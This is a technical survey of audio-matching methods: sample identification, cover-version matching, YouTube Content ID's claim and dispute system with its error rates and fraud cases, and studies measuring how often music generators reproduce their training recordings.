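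Dividing the pairs into training and test sets was difficult. When Araz and colleagues split them at random, 54% of the tracks in the test set also appeared in the training or validation data, so a network could have done well by memorising them. They tried keeping all linked tracks in the same set, but more than half of the tracks belonged to one group. About 2,000 of the tracks sample the drum break from "Amen, Brother" by the Winstons, and many of those also sample other popular records. Removing the tracks that sample more than one source broke the group into about 9,000 smaller ones, but discarded 23% of all the tracks.

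Araz and colleagues used the result to train a new system, SIE. Each training pair is ten seconds of audio from around the marked time in each song. They still add noise and randomly change the pitch and tempo, which improves accuracy even with real samples. SIE compares six-second windows and scored 0.758 on Sample100, the best result so far. SampleID scored 0.651 when retrained on the same real pairs, so more than half of SIE's advantage on this benchmark comes from its design and training method.

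On the much larger WhoSampled test set, with 10,444 queries, the scores were far lower: 0.389 for SIE, 0.299 for the retrained SampleID and 0.226 for the original SampleID. SIE matched the original SampleID when trained on only 5% of the real pairs, though the original had trained on a practically unlimited supply of artificial ones. Evidently, the effects that researchers apply at random don't closely imitate what producers do.

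The larger number of candidates explains only part of the drop from 0.758. SIE still scored 0.701 on SamplePairs, another small benchmark, with more than 5,000 candidates. The small benchmarks use hand-picked pairs, which may be easier to recognise. Gaps in WhoSampled also lower the score, because a genuine sample that nobody has reported counts as an error. Even so, 0.389 is probably a better guide than 0.758 to how such a system would perform on a real catalogue.

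### Matching the composition

Suno's version of "Atemlos" contains no sound from the original recording, so even a perfect sample identification system could miss it. *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026) proposes version matching for such cases. Early systems for version matching extracted the melody or chords of two songs and aligned the sequences step by step, which is too slow for a large catalogue. Newer systems compute embeddings, as neural fingerprinting does, but learn from different performances of the same song instead of distorted copies of one recording.

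In *ByteCover* (2020), Du, Yu and colleagues turned each track into a single embedding. Their system starts from a constant-Q spectrogram with one frequency step per semitone. It averages every 100 time steps into one step of about 2.3 seconds, which removes the exact timing of the notes. The network then rescales half of its internal features separately for each track, so that they have the same average and spread in every track. This tends to remove properties of the whole track, such as a bright or dull sound.

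The training data came from a collection of 108,523 recordings of 8,858 songs. One part of the training makes the network name the song that each recording belongs to. The other part uses a triplet loss, which compares a recording with another version of the same song and with a different song:

loss = max(0, d(version) − d(different song) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and the margin is 0.3. If the other version is at a distance of 0.5 and the different song is at 0.6, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the different song is at least 0.3 further away than the other version. The network learns to rely on melody and harmony without being explicitly trained to, because they are mostly what versions of a song still share when the singer, instruments, key and tempo all change.

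Du and colleagues reported a mean average precision of 0.836 on the test part of this collection, SHS100K, and 0.714 on a separate collection of 15,000 performances. Other researchers had trouble reproducing ByteCover's results until Serrà, Araz and colleagues came close with their own implementation, described in *Supervised Contrastive Learning from Weakly-Labeled Audio Segments for Musical Version Matching* (2025). Their implementation scored 0.813 on SHS100K but 0.595 on Discogs-VI, a larger collection in which most songs have just a few versions.

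One embedding per track is of little use when only the chorus matches, so Serrà and colleagues' own system, CLEWS, compares 20-second segments. Training it is difficult because the labels apply to whole tracks. Two recordings may be labelled as versions of the same song, but the verse of one is not a version of the chorus of the other, so the network should not be trained to treat them as alike.

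CLEWS takes eight segments from each track, which gives 64 distances for every pair of tracks. If the tracks are versions of the same song, it picks the two closest segments, sets them aside, picks the next closest two, and continues until it has five pairs. The average of these five distances is the distance d between the tracks. For tracks of different songs, d is just the smallest of the 64 distances. The training then minimises

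loss = mean of d² over versions + log(ε + mean of exp(−γd²) over different songs)

with γ = 5 and ε = 0.000001. The first term brings matching segments together, and the second pushes different songs apart. In the second term, two different songs at a distance of 0.2 contribute exp(−0.2) = 0.82, while two at a distance of 1 contribute exp(−5) = 0.007. Most of the effort therefore goes into separating different songs that sound alike.

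CLEWS scored 0.876 on SHS100K and 0.774 on Discogs-VI. It remained accurate when the query was a short excerpt, except at five seconds. Serrà and colleagues found that at this length even a human listener sometimes can't tell whether two excerpts are versions of the same music.

CLEWS learns from whatever covers have in common, whereas *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) is designed to isolate the melody. The researchers chose melody because an analysis of 17 German plagiarism cases found that courts gave it the most weight. They started from 1,568 instrumental pieces stored as digital scores, used a classifier to find the melody track in each, and generated three variations per piece. The variations change instruments, mute some of the accompaniment, split notes, rearrange chords, and shift the pitch and tempo. They then trained a network with a triplet loss to match ten-second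 segments of these variations. Two pieces count as a match if more than 20% of the segments in each resemble a segment of the other.

On variations of 78 pieces held back from training, the system was right 97% of the time. It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from the melody. Twelve listeners rated the melodies of matching pairs 4.5 out of 7 for similarity, but they also rated the pairs' other features 3.9, compared with 2.3 for unrelated pairs. The network could have used those other similarities, and Lu and colleagues saw signs that it also responds to musical texture. The test included no singing or real covers.

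All or nearly all of the system's errors were false matches. It found almost every related pair but also matched 6% of the unrelated ones. If that rate held in a search of 10,000 songs, each query would return about 600 false matches.

### What each added tolerance costs

A system that ignores changes of key cannot tell apart two songs that differ only in key, and the same is true of tempo, instruments or any other property. To see roughly how quickly this adds up, suppose a system stores one five-note phrase for each of a million songs, using the 12 note names and ignoring octaves, and that all possible phrases are equally common.

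| What the code keeps | Possible codes | Songs per code |
|---|---|---|
| The five notes | 248,832 | 4 |
| The four intervals between them | 20,736 | 48 |
| Whether each step goes up, down or stays level | 81 | 12,346 |

Storing intervals lets the system find a cover in another key, and storing only the direction of each step lets it find one with several altered notes. But each of these codes fits many more songs than a code made from the exact notes. Composers also use some patterns far more than others, so the codes for common patterns fit even more songs. Longer phrases help because they have many more possible codes, which is one reason version matching needs longer excerpts than fingerprinting.

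Embeddings don't have a fixed number of codes, but training has a similar effect on them. Araz and colleagues tested NMFP, CLEWS and several other systems on the same tracks from Discogs-VI, using both exact recordings and other versions. The table gives the percentage of ten-second excerpts for which the exact recording ranked first, before and after edits such as changes of pitch and tempo. The last column gives the mean average precision in searches for other versions of the same song. CLAP is one of the networks trained on written descriptions.

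| System | Exact recording, clean | Exact recording, edited | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP (fingerprint) | 97.4 | 48.8 | 0.010 |
| GraFPrint (fingerprint) | 71.0 | 36.3 | 0.014 |
| CLAP (general audio) | 84.5 | 32.1 | 0.019 |
| CLEWS (version matching) | 78.0 | 55.2 | 0.628 |

CLEWS finds versions that the fingerprints can't, but it is worse than NMFP at picking out the exact recording, partly because the collection contains other versions of the same songs, which CLEWS is designed to place close together. The right recording was among its first ten results 92.8% of the time. NMFP also has an advantage unrelated to how much variation each method tolerates, since it computes 19 embeddings for a ten-second query while CLEWS computes one. CLEWS scored 0.628, lower than in Serrà and colleagues' test on Discogs-VI, probably because this search used a faster, approximate method.

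Some studies of generative models use CLAP similarity to look for copied training data, but this measure was nearly useless for finding another performance of a song. Versions of one song in different genres may fit quite different descriptions and so get low similarity scores.

Better training can reduce this drawback. Araz and colleagues trained a system called Fish to match 20-second phrases from different versions, after adding noise and changing the pitch and tempo. It found the exact recording for 83.7% of clean excerpts and 74.4% of edited ones, and it was also better than CLEWS at finding versions in this collection. Fish did almost as well as SampleID on the WhoSampled test, scoring 0.207 against SampleID's 0.226, although it had not been trained to find samples.

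Sampling adds a geometric problem that better training can't remove. Suppose one track samples the drums of an old record and another samples its bass line. A system that finds both samples has to place both tracks close to the record, say at a distance of 0.3. The two tracks can be no more than 0.6 apart, even if they have nothing in common. Riou and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of using a single embedding for each piece of audio. A detailed comparison of the best candidates, like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, could in principle separate such tracks.

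None of these retrieval scores measures how often two independently written songs match. Every query in Sample100 has a correct answer, so the system has to rank that answer highly but never has to report that there is no match. Mean average precision depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't fall if every wrong song scores 0.95, as long as the right one scores 0.96. But in a search for memorised output, most generated tracks may have no source, so the operator needs a threshold that rejects them.

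Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the rejection of false matches on 300 true pairs and 300 false ones. Given one of each, their second network would score the true pair higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that error rate, a threshold low enough to catch most samples would also accept many false matches.

A correct match can also be unimportant, because many songs share a chord progression or drum pattern that nobody owns. For *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), three of the researchers listened to 213 matches between generated stems and training stems. They judged whether each pair contained the same composition, and whether the shared material was too common for its reuse to raise concern about plagiarism. All three agreed on the category for 84% of the matches.

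## How Content ID turns a match into a claim, and how often claims fail

Three researchers can judge 213 matches by ear, but Content ID made about 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, most of them automatically. Rights holders decide in advance what happens when the system finds their music, and uploaders can object afterwards. The system is good at finding recordings but less good at finding infringements, because a fingerprint doesn't show who owns a recording or who may use it.

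### From reference file to claim

Before anyone uploads the holiday video, the record label has sent YouTube a reference file of the song, along with the title, the countries where the label owns the rights, and a policy. YouTube offers three policies: block matching videos, monetise them by running ads, or just track how many people watch them. The policy can vary by country, so the same video may earn the label money in Canada and be unavailable in Japan.

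YouTube computes fingerprints from the reference file and searches uploads for them. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), reports that a Google patent describes two stages. The system first searches for the same recording. If it finds no match, it compares melodies, which can link a cover to the original composition. One video can receive several claims, because the label may claim the recording while a publisher claims the composition, and the owners may differ from country to country.

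When a match is uncertain, the system puts the potential claim in a queue for the rights holder to review. Otherwise it opens the claim and applies the policy automatically. For the holiday video, this probably means ads run and the label earns money from them. Rights holders monetised more than 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

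A claim doesn't give the uploader a copyright strike, which is a mark against the account. But any active claim blocks a Short (YouTube's short vertical video format) that is one to three minutes long, whatever policy the rights holder chose, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

The uploader can accept the claim, or clear it by muting the song, cutting the segment or replacing the music. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that uploaders outside the European Economic Area can now swap the song for an AI-generated instrumental.

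An uploader who has a licence for the song can instead dispute the claim. The claimant then has 30 days to release or reinstate it, and the claim lapses if the claimant does nothing. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request, which can take the video down and lead to a strike. The uploader can respond with a counter-notification. If YouTube accepts it, the video returns unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has filed a lawsuit. YouTube holds the ad revenue during the dispute and appeal, and pays it to whoever wins.

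The company that made the claim therefore also decides the first dispute over it. YouTube says it cannot determine whether a claimant owns a work or an uploader has a valid licence.

### Who may supply references

YouTube lets few companies supply reference files directly, because one bad file can trigger claims against thousands of videos. Applicants must show that they need a tool for large-scale claims, understand copyright, and have the staff to manage the system.

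YouTube's public form for removal requests is open to far more people than Content ID, and 295,531 rights holders used it in 2025. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of those requests to be probable false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for YouTube's other copyright tools.

Independent musicians can reach Content ID through distributors and rights-management firms, which submit references on their behalf for a fee or a share of the revenue. Many more people can therefore get files into the collection than there are approved companies.

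The table compares the last two years. Most of the 2024 figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Rights holders with access | 7,703 | 7,626 |
| Rights holders using it | 4,564 | 4,454 |
| Content ID's share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.43% | 99.48% |
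| Claims that uploaders disputed | about 0.54% | 0.51% |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 70% | 67% |

Automated matching produced nearly all of these claims. In 2024, rights holders made 0.31% of claims by hand, or about 6.9 million. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones. Rights holders use manual claims for videos that the software missed, and many of those contain only a brief or heavily altered excerpt, which leaves more to argue about. The higher dispute rate therefore doesn't show that people are worse at matching than the software.

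### What a dispute rate measures

Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million claims in 2025 and won about 8.7 million of those disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. This percentage counts only successful disputes, so it may differ from the system's error rate.

YouTube first published such figures for the first half of 2021, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them since. On the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Keller (2021) concluded in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that "overblocking is real". *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022), on the same blog, treated the low dispute rate as evidence that few Content ID claims were unjustified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejected YouTube's description of the system as balanced and said that unhappy creators have no real alternative to YouTube.

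The figures can't settle the argument, because very different error rates can produce the same overturn rate. If 0.35% of claims are wrong (about 8.7 million a year) and every affected uploader disputes and wins, uploaders overturn 0.35% of claims. They overturn the same share if 5% of claims are wrong (about 125 million a year) but only 7% of the affected uploaders dispute and win.

Many uploaders have little reason to object to a claim. A family whose holiday video has 40 views loses nothing when a label runs ads on it. Others may be afraid to, since an unfounded dispute can end in a strike. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they had lost. Those who appealed in 2025 won 75% of the time, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for claims that weren't appealed.

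Some claims that uploaders overturn are also correct matches. The claimant may release a claim after learning that the uploader has a licence, or may not respond to the dispute. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small 2023 study in which Berkowitz followed 29 disputed claims. The claimants approved 8 of the disputes and let the other 21 claims lapse.

### Testing with known answers

Arnórsson and colleagues avoided these problems by uploading music whose status they already knew. They made 15,740 private videos with blank screens and recorded which ones received claims.

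One test used 30-second previews of 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings from Spotify, covering all genres and levels of popularity. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them, or 55%, and 97.9% of the claims named the right work. The researchers could see the title of each reference file but couldn't hear its audio, so some of the apparent errors may be correct matches to mislabelled files.

Failed matching probably explains only a minority of the recordings without a claim. In 2007, Google engineers reported that a similar system recognised about 90% of degraded ten-second excerpts and 99.7% of full tracks. Among recordings of average popularity, about 90% of those from the three major labels received a claim, compared with 58% of those from other labels. The same software checked both groups, so the most likely explanation is that many smaller labels had supplied no reference file or had chosen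 not to claim. Among recordings from smaller labels, popular ones were much more likely to receive a claim than obscure ones.

Another test used 790 classical recordings that should have received no claims. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings had Creative Commons licences of a kind that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The system still claimed 359 of them (45%). Few YouTube uploads are free classical recordings, so the rate for all uploads may be very different. But the test shows that many claims in one part of the catalogue can be wrong even when the overall dispute rate is low.

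### Wrong recordings, false owners and lawful uses

The classical uploads received 417 claims, since some videos got more than one. Of these claims, 93% named the right composition, but none named the right recording. For example, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might match a 2010 recording by somebody else. This error matters because the 2010 performers have no rights in the earlier performance. It is also to be expected when a system tolerates differences between performances and doesn't have the right recording in its collection.

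A perfect match can still lead to a false claim if the claimant doesn't own the reference. In 2026 the folk singer Murphy Campbell received a notice that she was sharing the revenue from her own video of "Darling Corey". Someone using the name "Murphy Rider" had uploaded videos through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID, and used them to claim several of her performances. The songs are in the public domain, but Campbell owns her recordings of them. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, suggested that the person had noticed her recordings were missing from the recognition databases and had registered them first, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Vydia released the claims and banned the user.

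LaManna also said that 0.02% of Vydia's more than 6 million claims had proved invalid. Like a dispute rate, this figure presumably includes only the invalid claims that somebody noticed.

The company MediaMuv ran the same kind of scheme on a much larger scale. Its two owners falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. principal guilty of stealing millions in music royalties*. One of them confessed that they had hired people to search YouTube for Latin music that nobody was monetising, as TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* recounts. They downloaded the songs and submitted them as their own references, so more accurate matching would only have increased MediaMuv's income. MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID and worked through a trusted company that did, according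 to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*.

Claimants can also make this mistake honestly. A news channel once submitted a reference that contained NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. As a result, the channel claimed other channels' videos that used the same footage, including NASA's own.

Formal removal requests have a similar weakness. In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin lost a video of her own recording, which was five years old, after a complaint from Media Nov Records, a company founded in 2025. Two counter-notifications failed, and the company withdrew its request only after the news site 404 Media contacted it, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026).

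Finally, a use can be lawful even when the match is correct and the claimant owns the work. Shostakovich's First Symphony, for example, is under copyright in the European Union until 2045 but is already in the public domain in the United States. Arnórsson and colleagues collected claims on 630 compositions still protected in the EU. They found that 49% of the claims on works in the US public domain applied in the United States, compared with 62% of the claims on works still protected there.

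When the researchers compared only works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between 6 and 10 percentage points. Rights holders apparently choose the countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each piece. YouTube doesn't require them to give the date a copyright expires.

Licences can cause the same problem. Producers often license one beat to several musicians. If one of them submits a finished song as a reference, Content ID may claim the others' songs, even though they all paid for the beat. YouTube lists songs with licensed beats among the references that lead to invalid claims. Fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, may also allow a critic to play a few bars of a song in a review. Fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying, which a fingerprint does not record.

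### What to expect with generated music

Content ID can match more than exact copies. Its fingerprints tolerate a good deal of distortion, it also compares melodies, and the classical recordings in the audit matched performances by other people. LaManna's statement that an AI version of a song would not trigger a claim, because the fingerprint requires an exact match, is therefore too strong. But YouTube has reason to limit this tolerance. In its account of how uploaders alter videos to avoid detection, YouTube says the system must find transformed copies without matching works that are merely similar. Much generated music is merely similar to existing music, so a system that checked it for copies would face this problem far more often.

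YouTube has begun to apply the claim process to AI-generated content, though it looks for imitated people rather than copied works. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube added ways to dispute claims over AI likenesses in August 2026. Diab (2026) describes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* a tool that scans YouTube for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can ask YouTube to remove the content or leave it up. Such a tool probably would not find a copied tune sung in a new voice.

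The company that runs a music generator can search its own training files, so it avoids Content ID's problem of missing references. But the labels on those files may be unreliable. If the training data included the videos uploaded by "Murphy Rider", a match could lead to the wrong person. The company could tell which training file an output resembled, but it would need other evidence to find out who made the recording.

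A training track that contains widely shared material, such as a common drum loop, could also cause trouble by matching thousands of outputs, just as one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. YouTube uses automated checks and manual review to find bad reference files, and asks the rights holder to exclude the segment or withdraw the file. If the rights holder doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that depends on it. A generator's operator would need a similar procedure.

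Ownership and permission matter less when the aim is to find memorised output. A model that reproduces NASA footage or a Shostakovich symphony from its training data has memorised it, whoever owns the work. The operator should therefore record the match separately from any decision to block the output or pay for it. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest a similar separation for YouTube. It could give small rights holders wider access to matching while requiring stronger proof of ownership before they can block or monetise a video.

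Complaints would reveal even fewer errors for generated music than they do on YouTube. An uploader often knows where the soundtrack came from and whether it is licensed. Someone who typed a prompt usually doesn't know which training tracks the result resembles, so they would find it hard to dispute a wrong match or notice a missed one.

The operator would have to measure errors directly, as Arnórsson and colleagues did, by testing tracks whose sources are known. Some of the test tracks should have no source. Like Sample100, the audit included no such tracks, so it doesn't show how often Content ID would match a newly written song to an old one.

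## How well matching finds memorised music in model outputs

To test a detector, researchers need generated tracks that they know to be copies, but a good generator produces very few. Some researchers have therefore made a model memorise its training data on purpose, while others have pasted excerpts of one song into another. In the most informative test so far, researchers listened to everything that four search systems flagged and confirmed 32 copies. The best system found 29 of them, while CLAP, which Stable Audio's developers used to check their own models, found one.

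### Making a model memorise

In *Generation or Replication* (2023), Bralios, Wichern and colleagues produced copies by training a model on too little data. They used TANGO, a diffusion model that turns written descriptions into ten-second clips of everyday sounds, such as a sneeze or a cheering crowd. The released version had been trained on about 45,000 clips from the AudioCaps collection. They trained two more versions, one on 1,000 clips and one on 5,000, for the same number of steps, so each clip came up far more often in their training. They then prompted each model with the captions from its training set and searched that set for matches.

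They compared two fingerprints, a coarse spectrogram of 1,712 numbers and a CLAP embedding of 512. Sounds such as steady noise resemble many recordings and get high scores even when the model has copied nothing. To correct for this, Bralios and colleagues found the five most similar clips in a set of 1,000 unrelated sounds and calculated

corrected score = similarity − 0.5 × average similarity to those five clips

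Suppose a generated hiss has a similarity of 0.95 to a training clip, and the similarities for its five unrelated clips average 0.92. Its corrected score is 0.49. A generated dog bark with a similarity of 0.90 and an average of 0.50 scores 0.65. The threshold for spectrograms was about 0.50, so only the bark would count as a possible copy.

More than 90% of the sounds from the 1,000-clip model were almost identical to training clips, and both fingerprints detected them. In the harder test, on the 5,000-clip model, each method flagged 178 pairs, which Bralios and colleagues checked by hand. The spectrogram found 31 copies and CLAP found 28, but only 2 were on both lists. Either method alone would have missed about half of the 57 copies found in total.

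The true number could be much higher than 57. The spectrogram found only 2 of the 28 copies that CLAP detected. If those 28 were typical, the spectrogram missed about 93% of all the copies. The 28 probably weren't typical, because CLAP responds to the kind of sound, while the spectrogram responds to where the energy falls in time and frequency. Still, the two lists overlap so little that it would be unwise to treat either as complete.

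For the full model, the same spectrogram threshold flagged 2,278 pairs, but only about a dozen were copies. Precision fell from 17% to about 0.5%, mainly because copies were much rarer. Bralios and colleagues also found 88 groups of duplicate clips in AudioCaps. Duplicates are usually more likely to be memorised, but they found no generated sound that copied any of them.

### Planting copies in other songs

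In *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested five similarity metrics on copies they made without a generator. They cut excerpts of 1.5 to 15 seconds from 30-second song previews and pasted each one at a random point in another song of the same genre. Using 400 source songs in each of six genres, they made 120,000 test tracks. For each metric, they checked whether the tracks were more similar to their sources than ordinary songs of that genre were to each other.

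| Metric | What it compares | Response to planted copies |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | Embeddings linked to written descriptions | Similarity rose from 1.5 seconds and kept rising with length |
| DEfNet | Embeddings trained for music similarity | Similarity rose from 1.5 seconds and kept rising with length |
| CoverID | Melody and harmony | Similarity rose from 1.5 seconds in three genres and 3 seconds in the others |
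| KL divergence | The labels a sound classifier gives each track | Changed from 1.5 seconds, but hardly varied with length |
| Fréchet Audio Distance | The spread of CLAP embeddings in each track | Rated tracks with copies as less similar than ordinary songs |

The first four metrics became the open-source tool MiRA. KL divergence is the weakest of the four, and in dub music its average moved in the wrong direction.

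These results are averages over thousands of tracks, which can reveal differences too small to identify any single copy. Suppose planted copies raise a metric's average by a tenth of its standard deviation. With 4,000 tracks, that rise is more than six times the standard error, so it is statistically clear. But if you compared one track containing a copy with one that didn't, the track with the copy would score higher only about 53% of the time. Batlle-Roca and colleagues left users to choose a threshold and did not measure precision or recall.

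Planted copies are also easier to find than regenerated ones. A pasted excerpt contains the original sound, so an ordinary fingerprint could probably find it, as Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge. A generator synthesises the passage again, and the Encodec test by Singh and colleagues showed that decoding alone can make some fingerprints fail. The model may also change the instrument, key or tempo. MiRA's results are a best case because its test included none of these changes.

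### Similarity that listeners can hear

In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) worked with a real generator, VampNet, which produces variations on a short piece of audio. They collected 5 million three-second clips from its training songs and computed two general music embeddings, CLAP and CLMR, for each clip.

A listening test measured whether high similarity scores match what people hear. Listeners heard one clip and then chose which of two others was more like it. When one of the two came from the group with the highest similarity scores, listeners chose it 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. The embeddings therefore track overall likeness well, at least when the scores differ clearly. The listeners were not judging copying, though, and two clips can sound alike without either being a copy.

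Barnett and colleagues then generated 10,000 pieces with VampNet. For 32% of them, the closest training clip had a CLMR similarity of at least 0.875, the centre of the group that listeners had found most similar. They concluded that small sets of training songs had strongly influenced at least 30% of the outputs.

Their other figures make this doubtful. Real training clips had an average CLMR similarity of 0.872 to even their fifth-closest clip in the collection, while the generated pieces averaged only 0.846 to their closest. VampNet's outputs were therefore less similar to the training clips than those clips were to each other, although some of a real clip's neighbours may come from the same song. Barnett and colleagues also retrained VampNet on 30,550 songs instead of 795,000, which raised the generated pieces' average only to 0.850. TANGO copied far more when it had less training data,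 so a good measure of memorisation might have risen more.

They also tested how much a clip could change before the search failed to find the original. Both embeddings usually found it after a pitch shift of up to three semitones or a tempo change of up to 5%, but tempo changes above 10% caused many failures. In another test, they joined parts of two clips. To find the original, CLMR needed 50–60% of the three seconds to come from it, and CLAP needed more than 80%.

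In MiRA, CLAP did respond to a copy that filled only 5% of a track, but that test was easier. It required only a small rise in the average score, whereas here the original had to rank near the top among 5 million clips. An operator searching a training set would also need the original to rank near the top.

The 2026 listening study by Batlle-Roca and colleagues compared the experts' choices with the MiRA metrics for each musical attribute, and the results suggest which kinds of copying each metric can detect. CoverID best matched the experts' choices on melody and harmony, while CLAP and DEfNet best matched them on rhythm, timbre and voice. This fits the test by Araz and colleagues, in which CLAP was nearly useless for finding other performances of a song. The experts agreed with one another most about melody, at 82% on average, and least about harmony, at 75%.

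These results come mainly from human-made music. In 120 of the 300 sets, both candidates were outputs from Stable Audio Open, and the experts and the metrics hardly agreed on these sets. The method used to generate the clips had added audible artefacts, and the experts mostly answered that neither candidate matched. Another 30 sets came from published examples of suspected AI copying. The metrics gave similar results on these to those on human-made music, but 30 sets are too few for a precise comparison.

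### Comparing tokens

Developers can test a token model for memorisation more directly by giving it the start of a training clip and checking whether it continues with the same tokens as the recording. *MusicLM* (2023) describes such a test of Google's text-to-music model. The prompt contained up to ten seconds of a training clip, and the model continued for five seconds, or 125 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the originals exactly.

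Different tokens can stand for similar sounds, so MusicLM's developers also looked for approximate matches. They counted how often each token occurred in the two passages and calculated the smallest total change that would turn one set of counts into the other, where exchanging similar tokens counted as a smaller change. They then compared continuations with the wrong clips and set the threshold so that fewer than 0.01% of these mismatched pairs passed. About 1% of the real pairs passed.

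The model had not necessarily memorised 1% of the clips. If the prompt contains a simple drum loop and the model continues it, the output will resemble the real continuation even if the clip wasn't in the training data. The closest matches had unusually little variety. Their tokens averaged 1.0 bits of information each, equivalent to choosing between two equally common tokens, compared with the usual 4.6 bits, equivalent to choosing between about 24. Counting tokens also ignores their order, so a sequence of tokens would perfectly match its own reverse.

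*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) describes a simpler test of MusicGen on 20,000 training clips. The test compared only the first and roughest of the four tokens in each block, and counted a partial match when at least 80% of 250 tokens agreed position by position. A continuation with the right music could fail this test by starting a fiftieth of a second late, because every token would be shifted by one position.

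Both tests compare the output only with the clip that supplied the prompt. If the model switched to a memorised passage from another song, neither test would detect it.

### Six detectors on the same outputs

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* compares version matching, general embeddings and token tests on the same generated music. Most of the researchers work at Neutune, a music company in Seoul, and they tested their own generator, MixAudio. MixAudio makes individual stems and takes recordings as input instead of text. A prompt recording of one or two seconds sets the timbre of each stem. MixAudio usually also takes a context, a mix of other stems from the song, which sets the harmony.

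The researchers searched the training set for matches to 994 generated stems for guitars, keyboards, brass and similar instruments. Half were generated from the inputs of songs held back from training. The other half reused exact input combinations from training, which should be the most likely to make the model reproduce memorised music. For each stem in this half, the search excluded the song that had supplied the inputs.

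The researchers used four search systems: CLAP, MERT, and two version matching systems, CLEWS and their own musicDNA. For each system, they set the threshold so that it flagged 25 of the 497 stems from held-back songs, then applied the same threshold to the other 497 stems. Between them, the four systems flagged 171 of the 994 stems. Three of the researchers listened to each flagged stem alongside the training stem it had matched, without knowing which system had made the match. In 90% of cases, all three agreed on whether the stem was a copy.

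Of the 32 confirmed copies, only one was a clear case of memorisation. That stem reproduced a training recording that was not among its inputs. The other 31 involved recordings that were in the catalogue twice, often because a producer had delivered them once through an intermediary and again under a direct contract. In these cases, MixAudio received a short excerpt of one file, and its output matched the duplicate.

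In those 31 cases, the model may have memorised the recording or just followed the prompt closely, and you can't tell which by listening. This hardly affects the comparison of detectors, because the generated stem closely matches a training recording either way. But the number of memorised outputs could be anywhere from 1 to 32. Because of the duplicates, some of the held-back songs also weren't entirely new to the model. Of the 25 stems that musicDNA flagged in the held-back half, 9 matched a second copy of their own prompt recording in the training set.

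The researchers also applied versions of the MusicGen and MusicLM token tests to the 171 stems. The table shows results for five of the six detectors.

| Detector | Stems flagged | Confirmed copies | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| CLAP | 56 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MusicLM-style token counts | 34 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
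| MusicGen-style token positions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MERT, the sixth, did better than CLAP but missed most of the copies. It flagged 24 of the stems made from training inputs, of which 7 were copies and 17 were unrelated to the training stem.

Even with a high similarity threshold of 0.971, nearly all the pairs CLAP matched shared no melody or chord progression, and mostly just had a similar timbre. The researchers had already subtracted the average embedding to remove what all clips have in common. Isolated stems may be especially hard for CLAP, since two clean electric guitars sound much alike whatever they play. But CLAP and MERT also missed the one clear case of a memorised recording, which musicDNA and CLEWS both found.

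The precision figures depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each system flagged 25 stems from the held-back songs. Each system would therefore have flagged those stems even if MixAudio had copied nothing. A stricter threshold would probably raise musicDNA's precision above 0.49 but lower its recall. The systems also made different kinds of error. Ten of CLEWS's 38 false matches shared only something commonplace with the training stem, such as a stock chord progression, compared with one of musicDNA's 30.

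The recall figures are probably too high, because nobody listened to the 823 stems that no system had flagged for checking. This way of counting also favours the systems that chose the stems. In the TANGO experiment, if Bralios and colleagues had checked only the spectrogram's matches, CLAP would have appeared to find only 2 of 31 copies, and nobody would have known about the other 26 it found. The token tests had no part in choosing the 171 stems here, so they may also have found copies that were not counted. CLAP did help to choose them, so this bias can't explain its low recall.

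The researchers built musicDNA and also served as the listeners, so people without a stake in the result need to repeat the comparison. It also included only 32 copies, which gives 95% confidence intervals for recall of about 0.76 to 0.97 for musicDNA and 0.51 to 0.82 for CLEWS. The advantage of version matching over CLAP is far too large to be due to chance, but musicDNA's lead over CLEWS is less certain.

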